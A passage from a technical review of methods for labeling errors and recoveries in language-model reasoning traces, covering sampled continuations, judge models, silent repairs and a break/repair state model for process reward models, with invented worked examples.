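so V can fall by at most 1 − q at that token. Ko and colleagues call a cliff "deterministic" if the solver gave the token a probability above 99%. V can fall by no more than 0.01 there, while their test requires a measured drop of at least 0.18. Sampling noise, or some technical quirk in how the continuations restart, must have produced almost all of those drops. Their percentages imply that about 207 of the 709 cliffs, or 29%, are of this kind, including nearly half of those from Qwen3-8B. Ko and colleagues also found that training models to avoid deterministic cliffs helped least. They explain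 this by how hard it is to change a near-certain choice, but it is also what one would expect if there was nothing to avoid.

Because the test runs at every token, it would flag about one false cliff every 300 tokens even if V stayed at exactly 0.5. Bulut cites work by Eric Bigelow and colleagues that also attributes much of the apparent token-to-token movement in such curves to sampling noise. Anyone who searches a long trace for its largest drop should therefore sample again at that point before labeling it.

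The same inequality applies to whole steps. In the pen problem, V falls from 0.90 to 0.40 at step 2, so the solver writes that step at most one time in six. A large drop therefore marks a mistake the solver rarely makes. A mistake it makes nearly every time produces no drop, because V is already low beforehand. Ko and colleagues saw this with Llama-3.2-1B on AIME 2025, where V stayed below 0.05 throughout all 30 failed traces and no token qualified as a cliff.

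### Cutting before or after the error

The starting point for sampling depends on what the label should mean. Continuations from just before the error show whether the solver could have avoided it, and those from just after show whether the solver could have repaired it.

The "locally recoverable" label in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* relies on a cut before the error, so it tests whether the error was avoidable. In trace B, that cut would come after step 1, where V is 0.90, so eight continuations would almost certainly include a success. This would be true whether the solver corrects a wrong price 40% of the time or never.

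The traces came from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model working on competition problems. A judge model, with human checks, marked each segment as valid or invalid. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the trace, so for most failures the solver restarted with little earlier reasoning, and the test is nearly the same as checking whether a second attempt at the problem would succeed.

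*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found even less correct work to keep. Only 32.9% of one model's failed solutions contained a false equation that the study could locate, and in 51.6% of those it was in the first step. At most about 16% of the failures therefore had a correct stretch before the first false equation. The study concludes that repairing the others amounts to a new attempt at a question the model has just failed. The true share with a correct stretch may be somewhat higher, since a solver can also go wrong after several correct steps without writing a false equation, for example by misreading the question. Still, the result shows why a successful continuation sampled from before the error is weak evidence that the error was recoverable.

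Sampling continuations from just before and just after the error, as Ko and colleagues did with their cliffs, gives more information than sampling from one side alone. In the pen problem, the estimated chance of success is 0.90 before the error and 0.40 after it, so this solver will usually avoid the mistake and will often recover if it makes it. If the values were 0.90 and 0.02, the error would be just as avoidable but practically unrecoverable. If they were 0.05 and 0.04, the solver would have had almost no chance to begin with, and the error would have changed little.

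### Comparing with a fresh start

A low success rate after an error doesn't prove that the error caused the failures. The problem may be too hard for the solver, or too few tokens may remain. To separate these explanations, the labeler needs to know how often the solver succeeds when it starts again from the question alone.

Bulut made this comparison with two small open models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, on 89 competition problems, which gives 178 model-problem pairs. For each pair, Bulut cut one long trace at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and sampled continuations with a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens. The models also solved each problem from scratch with budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Bulut compared a continuation from token 3,000, for example, with a fresh attempt that had about 4,000 tokens, so that both used the same total.

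Bulut originally asked about breakthroughs, the points where a trace suddenly seems to become solvable, but most of them disappeared under this control. In an early set of problems, Ministral-3 seemed to reach a breakthrough partway through its traces. When Bulut raised the continuation budget from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes only 16 tokens long. The apparent breakthrough was the point where the remaining work first fit within 1,024 tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations showed a large advantage for the prefix that a fresh start could not match.

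The same confusion can arise with errors. Suppose a solver makes a mistake at token 6,000, has 2,000 tokens left, and succeeds in 20% of continuations. If fresh attempts with 8,000 tokens succeed 90% of the time, the solver lost most of its chance of success over the first 6,000 tokens. If fresh attempts also succeed only 20% of the time, its chance is the same as it was at the start. Comparing the continuations with fresh attempts limited to the remaining 2,000 tokens shows whether the solver would now do better to abandon the trace.

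The fresh attempts also showed that the two models failed for different reasons. On problems that weren't solved almost immediately, Ministral-3 solved none with 1,024 tokens, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4 solved between 10% and 12% regardless of the token limit. A low success rate late in a trace may therefore largely reflect too few remaining tokens for Ministral-3, but more likely reflects the difficulty of the problem for Gemma-4.

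Continuing from a long prefix can still work better than starting again. In nine cases where Bulut could match the budgets exactly, continuing won every time, with a median advantage of 0.31. However, the last cut in each of those nine traces had led to success, so the result doesn't show how useful a prefix containing an error is. The study also covered only two small, compressed models, with one original trace per combination and four to eight samples per cut.

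Subhnil and colleagues build the fresh start into their labels. Using failed traces by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, they estimate V for the question alone and then along the trace, and sort the failures into three types:

- In a capability gap, the solver's success rate is at or below 0.1 from the start and never rises above it.
- In a near miss, the trace ends in a wrong answer although it was recoverable at every cut.
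- In the remaining traces, recovery is possible at first and is lost at a particular step.

Capability gaps were the most common type for both models, and fewer than half of the failed traces were recoverable even at the start. Looking for a fatal step in traces that were unrecoverable from the start would be pointless. Trace B would be a near miss, because its success rate is still 0.30 after step 3.

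*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) separates failures caused by unlucky sampling, which more attempts will fix, from structural failures, which persist however many attempts are made. It tells them apart by the statistical pattern of results across failed attempts, without using the text of those attempts. This supports sampling continuations rather than reading the trace to judge whether the solver could have succeeded.

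### How far the label depends on the solver

Sampled labels reflect the ability of the model that writes the continuations to recover, and this is often not the model that wrote the trace. Yang and colleagues used the hard estimate to label every step in 1,000 solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They did this once with continuations from that model and once with continuations from a Llama model of similar size that they had trained on the same data. The two sets of labels agreed on 79% of steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer.

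The 79% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps each model marked as correct. If both had marked 80%, they would have agreed on 68% by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.34. Part of the disagreement is sampling noise, though. If a model labels a step with V = 0.10 twice, using eight continuations each time, the two labels will differ 49% of the time. Having one model label every step twice would show how much of the 21% disagreement comes from the change of solver.

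Yang and colleagues also trained two scorers on the same solutions, one with sampled labels and the other with labels from a judge model. For each of 500 competition problems, each scorer chose the answer it rated highest out of 64. When the Qwen model had written the answers, the scorer trained on sampled labels was right on 76.0% of problems and the one trained on judge labels on 78.6%. With answers from the Llama model, the figures were 43.6% and 51.8%. Both fell mainly because Llama's answers were worse, but the drop was larger for the scorer trained on sampled labels, which came from Qwen's continuations.

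These results are evidence against using sampled labels to measure correctness. Recoverability does depend on the solver, so the model that made the error should write the continuations. A stronger model would repair some errors that the original solver almost never would, making them look recoverable.

Even the same model can give different results if the prompt changes. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* also tested adding a short text at each cut before the model continued. Putting "Wait" or an instruction to try another way into the model's own reasoning hardly changed its success rate, but sending the same text as a new user message raised the rate substantially. A model can therefore fail to recover on its own from a prefix but succeed after a user message. Labelers who want the solver's unaided chance of recovery should add nothing to the prefix, and they should record anything they do add.

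### What sampled labels cost

Each cut needs K continuations that run to the end of the problem. If a labeler cuts the trace after each of its S steps, the average continuation is about half as long as the trace, so the samples contain roughly K × S / 2 times as many tokens as the trace. With eight continuations per cut and 16 steps, they contain about 64 times as many.

Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 hours of Nvidia A100 processor time to label nearly a million steps with eight continuations each, or about 83 seconds per step. Using 24 continuations would triple that time but lower the upper bound on V to 0.10 when all of them fail.

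Sampling after every token takes far more compute, because the number of cuts also grows with the length of the trace. For a trace of T tokens and K continuations per cut, the total is about K × T² / 2 tokens. A 1,000-token trace with 64 continuations per cut requires about 32 million tokens. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 A100 hours for their 1,610 traces, averaging a little over half an A100 hour per trace on grade-school problems and about seven and a half on AIME 2025.

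Liangchen Luo and colleagues reduce the sampling needed with OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of the trace, keeps the half in which success was lost, and repeats. This takes only a few cuts, but it assumes that a trace never regains its chance of success after losing it. Bulut objects that many prefixes have intermediate success rates, which doesn't fit a single switch from good to bad. The method also fails on Trace A. Some continuations from a cut after step 3 succeed, so a search based on the hard estimate moves on to the later steps and never examines the false price in step 2.

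Ko and colleagues concluded that coarser cuts were inadequate because checking every fourth token found only 41% of the cliffs they had located by checking every token. But a coarser search would usually miss a false cliff caused by noise at one token, so the low figure is weaker evidence against coarse cuts than it appears.

A compromise that takes fewer samples is to scan coarsely and then sample more where it matters. Subhnil and colleagues merge text into steps of at least 400 tokens, test every second step after the first few with eight continuations, and return to some of the cuts with 16. Labelers who already know from reading where the error is can use even fewer samples, because they need only one cut before the error and one after it. At K = 24, that takes 48 continuations, compared with 384 for cutting after all 16 steps of the same trace.

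## Reading later steps for a correction

A labeler can avoid nearly all of that sampling by having a language model judge every step of a finished trace. Because the model sees the steps that follow an error, it can mark the step that corrected the error as well as the error itself. These labels describe a single trace and don't estimate the solver's chance of recovery. But the model can also identify which sampled continuations succeeded only after a correction, which helps to separate a correct step from an error that the solver tends to repair.

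### Error propagation and error cessation

Yang and colleagues give their judge two rules for the steps that follow an error:

- Error propagation: a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error and neither corrects it nor takes a new approach.
- Error cessation: a step is right if it corrects the earlier error, or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

In Trace A, the solver wrongly prices a group of pens at $3 in step 2 and corrects the price in step 4, so the steps are labeled + − − + +. Step 3 is wrong by propagation because it takes 25% off the wrong total, and step 4 is right by cessation because it corrects the price. Trace B stops after step 3 and is labeled + − −.

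Other researchers do not label steps like step 3. In an example from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a model drops the parentheses from a logical expression and then evaluates the altered expression correctly. The paper treats the correctness of those later steps as undefined and discards everything after the first wrong step. Jia and colleagues label whole prefixes because they also consider the correctness of individual later steps ill-defined. Both policies avoid an arbitrary choice about whether such steps are correct, but neither records a later correction. Yang and colleagues count a step as wrong if its starting point is wrong.

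Their judge receives the problem, the numbered steps and the reference answer, and labels each step 0 or 1 with a short reason. A third rule in its instructions gives the last step a 1 if its answer matches the reference and a 0 if it doesn't. This rule can contradict propagation. Suppose a solver prices the pens at $12 and then takes off 50% by mistake, which gives $6, the reference answer. The last step gets a 0 by propagation but a 1 by the third rule, and the instructions don't specify which rule takes precedence. Yeadon and colleagues found that seeing the reference answer doesn't help a judge find an error in a trace whose final answer is right.

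One published example shows why the judge has to assess what a step does rather than how it opens. The problem asks which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. One runner, Briana, covered 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, so her speed is 1.6, but in step 5 the solver gets 0.625. The solver ranks the runners with the wrong number in step 6, then opens step 7 with "Wait a minute" but repeats the ranking. In step 8, the solver announces a recheck, divides 2.5 by 4, gets 0.625 again and declares the calculations correct. The solver doesn't notice the mistake until step 9, and then puts Briana second. The judge, OpenAI's o1, gave a 0 to steps 5 through 8 and a 1 to the other seven. Labeling only up to the first error would have stopped at step 5.

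### How well the judge and its labels did

Yang and colleagues first needed traces divided into sensible steps. Splitting at blank lines breaks long reasoning into too many fragments, so they replaced all line breaks in about 2,000 existing solutions with spaces and had a language model divide the text again. This model kept related sentences together, made each step a separate unit of reasoning, and limited the number and length of the steps. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these solutions so that it wrote new ones already divided into steps. Solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, averaged about 13 steps, and solutions to AIME 2024 averaged about 26.

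To compare judges, people with bachelor's or graduate degrees reviewed each judge's labels step by step. They accepted a label only if both the score and the stated reason were sound.

| Judge | Labels the reviewers accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% |
| o1 | 96.3% |

All three models date from 2024, and the one that reasons at length before answering was far ahead. Its 96.3% applies to single steps, though. If the mistakes were independent, only about 61% of 13-step solutions would have every label right, and about 38% of 26-step solutions. For GPT-4o, the share at 13 steps would be under 1%. Mistakes probably cluster, so the true shares are probably higher. The reviewers read the judge's reasons before deciding, so they may have accepted some labels that they would not have given themselves.

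Yang and colleagues used a judge following these rules to collect 1.7 million training samples, then trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on them. They tested it on 800 solutions with step labels from o1 and from people. The scorer reached an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best baseline. F1 here combines precision, the share of steps called right that were right, with recall, the share of right steps that the scorer recognized.

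The gap is more meaningful than the two numbers suggest. One baseline recognized 99.4% of the right steps, but only 61.3% of the steps it called right were right. This suggests that it approved nearly every step and that roughly 60% of the steps in the test were right. On such a test, a scorer that approved everything would get an F1 of about 0.75. The best baseline, with a precision of 0.634, was hardly better than that. The new scorer had a precision of 0.850 and a recall of 0.806, so it did catch wrong steps. However, it had an advantage because o1 helped label the test and o1's style of judgment had shaped its training data.

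The scorer also outperformed the competing scorers when the steps were split more crudely. For each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, Yang and colleagues had each scorer pick one of ten solutions by a different small reasoning model, at most two of which were correct. Their scorer picked a correct solution for 16 problems when the text was split at words such as "reconsider", and for 15 when it was split at blank lines. The best competing scorer picked a correct solution for 11 and 10 problems, respectively.

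### Does labeling past the first error help?

Comparing the scorer with others trained on labels cut off at the first error isolates the effect of the later labels. The scorer's success alone doesn't establish that effect, since its training data also came from longer solutions and a better judge than most. The table gives the full MATH500 results, including the scorer that received extra truncated solutions to make up the number of labels.

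| Answers to choose from | Truncated labels | Truncated, with extra solutions | Complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| 16 | 77.4% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| 32 | 77.6% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

Averaged over the four rows, the scorer with complete labels beat the plain truncated one by about one percentage point. The gain disappeared once the amount of supervision was equal (78.6% versus 78.5%). This test is not sensitive to corrections, because a scorer can choose well among finished answers without recognizing them. A better test would be the set of solutions that contain a corrected error, on which the accuracy of three public scorers fell sharply. The published comparison on that set includes only those three.

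### Discounting successes that needed a correction

Reading later steps can also fix hard estimates, which label a wrong step correct whenever the solver repairs it in at least one continuation. Xie and colleagues built a filter called reflection-aware label correction, in which a judge reads the problem, the earlier steps and each successful continuation. The filter discounts a continuation if a later step corrected the step under test.

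For trace A, take the invented counts from before, with eight continuations per step.

| Step of trace A | Successes out of 8 | Successes left after the judge | Hard estimate before | Hard estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 pens are 4 groups | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Each group costs $3, so $12 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. 25% off leaves $9 | 3 | 0 or 3 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 4. Wait, a group costs $2, so $8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
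| 5. 25% off leaves $6 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

All five successes from step 2 reached $6 by replacing the $3 price, so the count falls from 5/8 to 0/8 and step 2 is correctly labeled wrong. The label for step 3 depends on how the judge reads its instructions, which tell it to blame a step only for a flaw that originated there. The flaw came from step 2, but the solver also had to replace the $9 in step 3, so a judge could defend either label. Propagation avoids this ambiguity and marks step 3 wrong.

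The hard estimate makes the method sensitive to missed corrections. Step 2 has five successful continuations, and if the judge misses the correction in just one of them, the step counts as correct again. A judge that misses each correction with 10% probability, independently, would leave the wrong label in place 41% of the time. False alarms, where the judge sees a correction that isn't there, do the most damage where the solver rarely succeeds, because a single one can then remove a correct step's only success.

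Recording both numbers for step 2 labels it as both wrong and recoverable, because 5/8 estimates the solver's chance of success and 0/8 indicates that success depends entirely on repair. This also requires a judge to read the sampled continuations. Xie and colleagues labeled about a million steps with eight continuations each, so the judge may have had to read up to eight million.

They checked the corrected labels against the human labels in PRM800K, using continuations from seven Qwen models and a 7-billion-parameter judge. With continuations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.685. It rose about 13 points with each of two larger general-purpose models, but only 3 to 7 points with the four models specialized in mathematics, whose sampled labels were better to begin with. A judge twice the size was not reliably better, and with continuations from the largest model its F1 was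 0.634, against 0.680 for the smaller judge.

Xie and colleagues describe their method as a high-precision filter, but their published accuracy and F1 suggest that it is not. The filter can only change a step's label from correct to incorrect, so the two figures are consistent only if F1 measures the detection of incorrect steps. On that reading, the filter changed about a fifth of all labels for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about a third of those changes contradicted the human label. With the model whose continuations supplied their training data, it changed about 11% of labels, and close to four in ten of the changes were wrong. The filter still fixed more labels than it spoiled, but a step that loses its positive label this way may well have been correct.

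The benefit carried over to a scorer trained on the labels. The figures below are F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| ProcessBench subset | Plain sampled labels | After correction | After iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 48.7 | 67.6 | 77.9 |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 32.5 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.6 | 28.8 | 44.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.9 | 28.5 | 42.8 |
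| Average | 30.4 | 44.3 | 57.4 |

In iterative training, the scorer rates every step in its own training data. If a rating differs from the label by more than a threshold, it replaces the label, and training starts again. Xie and colleagues did this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1. Without iterative training, the judge that looks for corrections added about 19 points on the two easier subsets but only 8 or 9 on the two harder ones. On hard problems, the solver often fails from a good step, and the judge can't fix that step's label if every attempt from it fails. Iterative training helped more on the harder subsets.

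In one of their cases, a solver factors 10101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A scorer trained on plain sampled labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after the correction and to 35.8 after the iterative training. The iterative training is of no use for judging recoverability, because by then the labels record the scorer's own rating of the step instead of the solver's chance of reaching the correct answer.

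### Repairs that leave no trace in the text

A judge that looks for a correction can only find one that the solver wrote down, but a model can recover from an error without writing one. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how models recover in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They took correct solutions to arithmetic word problems, changed one number, cut the text there and had the model continue. They made sure by hand that carrying the changed number forward would have led to a wrong answer. Three annotators sorted the recoveries into five kinds. In three of these, which Yee and colleagues call faithful, the text supports the right answer: the model points out the error, redoes the calculation without comment, or states the correct value straight afterward. In the two unfaithful kinds, the model reaches the right answer after text that is incoherent or shows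 no sign of a repair.

The table gives the results for calculation errors in grade-school problems, as shares of all responses.

| Model | Recovered | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 51.8% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.6% | 3.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.2% | 1.1% | 41.1% |

For two of the three models, a judge reading for corrections would have missed nearly every recovery. Even some faithful recoveries don't announce the correction, so a judge told to find an explicit retraction would miss those too. In 2024, Yee and colleagues tried to automate the sorting but could not build an accurate annotator from a language model. Judges have improved a great deal since then.

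The same experiments suggest that repeated errors are harder to recover from. GPT-4 recovered from 78.6% of the calculation errors when the wrong number appeared once, but from only 26.5% when it appeared twice. The recovery rate fell much less on some of the easier problem sets. Telling Claude 3 Opus to watch for mistakes and fix them made it acknowledge its corrections more often, and faithful recoveries rose from 3.2% to 15.9%. The instruction makes repairs easier to label, but it also changes how often the model makes them, so the labels would no longer describe its unaided behavior.

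Later work confirms that models can recover silently from errors that experimenters insert into their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found corrections ranging from implicit to explicit, even in models not specially trained to correct themselves. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, the R1 models still recovered silently when the experimenters hid the question, so they were not simply solving the problem again in the final answer.

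Planted errors seem to be a special case. The same study also examined ordinary reasoning, with no errors inserted. When a model's reasoning on a grade-school problem reached a wrong conclusion, its final answer was still right 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the model. On competition problems, the share was at most 9%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched ordinary traces for silent corrections and found none, except where the model had probably seen the question during training. Yee and colleagues were less sure. Among 74 flawed GPT-4 solutions with no planted error, they found six in which the model tried to skip over intermediate steps, which resembles their unfaithful recoveries.

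A planted mistake appears among steps that the model worked out correctly, and it may contradict what the model would otherwise have written. The model's own mistakes are more likely to agree with the rest of its reasoning. This would explain the difference, though none of these studies tests it. Whatever the cause, a labeler should expect silent repair to be common in datasets built by inserting errors and rare in ordinary traces.

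A model's text may also omit information about its errors that is present in its activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether a trace was correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one 95% of the time. A classifier that used surface features of the text reached 0.59, barely better than guessing. Models rated their confidence in wrong traces at 4.55 out of 5 on average. A judge could do better than the surface classifier, which doesn't check the mathematics, but a solver's stated confidence is poor evidence about whether it has made a mistake.

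A judge can catch the milder cases by comparing values instead of looking for phrases that signal a correction. If a group costs $3 in step 2 and a later step multiplies four groups by $2 without comment, the solver has replaced the price, and the judge can record that in the label. If the correct value first appears in the final answer, nobody can tell where the correction happened, so the right label is "unclear".

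### Announced corrections that change nothing

The opposite mistake is to credit a repair because the solver announced one. Step 8 of the running problem is such a case, and the DeltaBench annotators judged most reflections useless. Nearly all long traces show signs of revision. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) measured backtracking at several levels of strictness, and at one middle level found it in 93.0% to 95.8% of correct traces on AIME 2024 and at least 99.8% of wrong ones. The timing of backtracking is more informative, since wrong traces were about six times as likely as correct ones to be in a state of heavy revision in the final stretch.

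Solvers often find a real problem but fail to fix it. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) followed eleven models through 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the layout of characters encode a word or phrase. At each stage, they recorded the candidate answer, the evidence for it and any conflict between them. Of the traces in which a model explicitly detected a conflict, 32.7% to 66.9% contained no effective revision afterward, depending on the model. Models also dropped better interpretations after finding them. Doubao 2.1 Pro, for example, failed to keep 653 of the 1,084 better states it reached.

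Language models labeled the steps in that study, and some of the solvers showed little of their reasoning. GPT-5.5's visible text averaged about 154 characters per puzzle, while Kimi K3's averaged more than 19,000. The rates for the terse models therefore reflect how much reasoning was visible more than how those models revise.

*TuringSpace* (2026) describes the same behavior in models solving interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots. In 19.8% of failed attempts, the model worked out the correct solution and supported it with an observation or a calculation, but it usually returned to its first belief and tended to invent evidence for that belief. A hasty judge may treat the correct statement in such a trace as a correction, even though the error still determines the outcome.

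*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) has a labeling prompt that handles these cases well. It credits a step with a successful repair only if all of the following hold:

1. The step tries to verify or repair an earlier belief.
2. It checks correctness and does not merely compare approaches.
3. The earlier belief was actually wrong.
4. The step exposes the error and replaces it with a correct belief.

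Rechecking a right answer fails the third condition, and reaffirming a wrong one fails the fourth. The prompt lists words like "check" and "recompute" as hints that never override the outcome. Under these rules, step 4 of trace A counts as a repair, but it would not if the solver had written "Wait, let me check the price: $3 a group, so $12". The rules cover only the step itself, so a TuringSpace model that finds the right solution and then abandons it would still get credit. Catching that requires checking whether the later steps use the corrected value.

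### Correct steps that the solver retracts

A step that a model later corrects is often valid, though both kinds of judge treat the correction as evidence that the step was wrong. Lee and colleagues identified cases in which a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement, and had another model judge the validity of both versions. It judged 84% of the corrections valid, and 64% of the statements they replaced. Some of those valid statements were presumably like step 3 of trace A, a sound inference from a wrong number, which the solver had good reason to replace. Even so, a judge that marked every retracted statement as an error would mislabel many of them.

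Puzzles allow a stricter check, because a program can work out whether a solution is still reachable from any point. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this to study Qwen3-8B on logic grids, arithmetic puzzles and planning problems. It turned each trace into a tree of intermediate results to check whether lines of reasoning the model rejected could still have succeeded. The model rarely returned to a good line after rejecting it for a false reason. The typical false rejection took up 37.5% of the trace's tokens, but it did not make a wrong answer more likely.

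Abandoning a finished solution was more serious. Between a sixth and a third of the failed traces contained a complete, correct solution at some point, but the model kept searching, and in most of these cases it then gave a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. Its checks also caught fewer than a third of the derivations that its earlier results did not allow.

An automatic scorer can also mistake a correct retraction for an error. In one logic-grid trace, a public process reward model passed a step that contradicted the current assumption and flagged the later step that correctly withdrew it. In the rebus study, models changed between zero and 11.1% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones, depending on the model. The highest figure came from a model that was seldom right at first, so it rests on few puzzles.

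Reflection-aware correction is particularly prone to this problem because its judge is given only continuations that reached the right answer. Suppose a continuation of the pen problem returns to step 1 with "Wait, grouping the pens is wrong, I should price them one at a time", then works out that 12 pens at two-thirds of a dollar cost $8 and correctly gets $6. Step 1 was correct, but the judge sees a confident retraction followed by a correct answer, and may well treat the retraction as justified. Such mistakes could account for some of the changed labels that contradict the human ones.

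The order of the questions offers some protection. A judge can first see only the problem and the steps up to and including the one under test, and decide whether that step is wrong. It then reads the later steps and looks for a correction. If the judge found no error but the solver later retracts the step, a person should compare the two versions and decide which is right. In the pen example, this takes a few seconds, since 4 groups of 3 are 12 pens.

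## Tracking whether an error is still in force

When a judge checks later steps for a correction, a repaired error gets two separate labels, a minus where the solver went wrong and a plus where it recovered, with nothing to connect them. Another approach is to label the state of the solution after each step. The state is valid if the reasoning the solver currently relies on contains no unresolved error, and invalid otherwise.

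Step labels and state labels often match. In Trace A, the solver prices a group of pens at $3 in step 2 and corrects the price to $2 in step 4. Under the propagation and cessation rules, the steps are labeled + − − + +, and the states are valid, invalid, invalid, valid, valid. The labels differ when a solver moves on without fixing an error. The airline agent that booked the wrong day gets a + for its correct answer about baggage, but the state is still invalid because the customer has the wrong flight.

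State labels also settle step 3 of trace A without a special rule, because the solver is still using the wrong price there.

### Break and repair probabilities

Gan and colleagues built a process reward model around this idea, Reasoning State Propagation. For each step t it estimates two probabilities:

- The break probability α_t is the chance that the step introduces an unresolved error, given that the state before it was valid.
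- The repair probability β_t is the chance that the step resolves or replaces the error, given that the state before it was invalid.

Together they form a two-by-two transition matrix, M_t.

| | Valid after step t | Invalid after step t |
|---|---|---|
| Valid before step t | 1 − α_t | α_t |
| Invalid before step t | β_t | 1 − β_t |

The model keeps a pair of probabilities, p_t, for the valid and invalid states. It starts from p_0 = [1, 0], because a solution with no steps has no errors, and updates the pair after every step:

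p_t = p_{t−1} M_t

For the probability of a valid state, written g_t, this means

g_t = g_{t−1} × (1 − α_t) + (1 − g_{t−1}) × β_t

The table shows the update applied to trace A, using invented break and repair probabilities. In the last column, β is always zero, so repair is impossible.

| Step of trace A | α | β | Probability of a valid state | The same with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 pens are 4 groups | 0.02 | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
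| 2. Each group costs $3, so $12 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3. 25% off leaves $9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 4. Wait, a group costs $2, so $8 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 5. 25% off leaves $6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

Step 3 has a low break probability because the discount itself is correct, but this hardly matters because the state is probably already invalid. At step 4, the high repair probability raises the probability of a valid state to 0.13 × 0.95 + 0.87 × 0.90 = 0.91. Trace B stops after step 3 and ends at 0.13, so a selector that compares final scores picks trace A. Without the repair term, trace A ends at 0.08 and trace B at 0.09, so the selector picks the wrong answer.

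The repair probability describes a step the solver has already written, not the solver's chance of recovering. After step 2, both traces score 0.10, whether the solver goes on to fix the price 40% of the time or never.

### How final answers teach the model about repairs

Breaks and repairs don't need to be labeled directly. Training compares each human step label with the probability of a valid state after that step. When a solution has only a final answer, training compares the answer's correctness with the probability of a valid state at the end. The total loss is the sum of these two losses.

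A step label trains different probabilities depending on the state before the step. If that state was certainly valid, the update reduces to g_t = 1 − α_t, so the label trains the break probability α_t. If it was certainly invalid, the update reduces to g_t = β_t, so the label trains the repair probability β_t.

The human labels come from a random 20% of PRM800K, where labeling stops at the first error. Nearly every labeled step therefore follows a valid state and provides evidence only about breaks. Most of the evidence about repairs has to come from solutions labeled only by their final answers, and Gan and colleagues included three of these for every step-labeled solution. Because the human labels also had too few repairs to check the learned probabilities, they had a language model, Qwen3-32B, judge about 10,000 pairs of neighboring steps. Repair probabilities were generally higher where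 Qwen3-32B judged that an error had been resolved than where it judged that one persisted.

Trace A shows how a final answer can provide this evidence. A solver can reach a correct answer either by making no error or by making one and repairing it. Conditioning the model's probabilities in the table on $6 being correct raises the probability that the state was valid after step 2 only from 0.099 to 0.103, because the repair at step 4 already explains the answer. If β were zero, the same answer would raise that probability to 1. Jia and colleagues make this inference when they treat every trace with a correct answer as free of errors.

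With these numbers, training on the correct answer raises the repair probability at step 4 about twenty times as strongly as it lowers the break probability at step 2. This works only if the model already assigns a substantial break probability to step 2, which it learns to do from the human labels.

A solution can also reach the correct answer with an error still unresolved, for example by pricing the pens at $12 and then taking off 50%. To limit such cases, Gan and colleagues used an existing set of final-answer labels that had been filtered with another reward model to keep high-confidence responses.

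### Results, and what removing repair costs

The main version uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Gan and colleagues tested it in four ways. In best-of-N, it chose among 8 to 128 finished answers from each of six models. In beam search, it chose which partial solutions to extend. They used ProcessBench to measure how well it located first errors. In reinforcement learning, it supplied step rewards whenever all the sampled answers to a problem were wrong. The table compares it with versions that each lack one ingredient. ProcessBench figures are F1 scores, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

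| Version | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Repair probability fixed at zero | 73.6 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| Final answers train only the last transition | 73.9 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Final answers only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |

Removing repair lowers the score most in beam search, by 3.3 points. This makes sense because the search has to decide whether to keep a partial solution that went wrong and has since recovered, and without repair that solution's score can never rise again. The loss in best-of-N is only 0.8 points, and the paper gives no error bars. ProcessBench can't reward a scorer for recognizing a repair, since it tests only for the first error. None of the four tests isolates solutions with a corrected error, the case where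 Yang and colleagues found that public scorers did so badly.

The full model's gains over other scorers are uneven. In best-of-N it scores 74.4%, almost level with the 74.1% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on far more step labels. On ProcessBench it scores lower than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (65.8 against 70.5). Its clearest lead is in beam search, where it reached 79.8% on competition problems with twelve continuations of each partial solution, against 75.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

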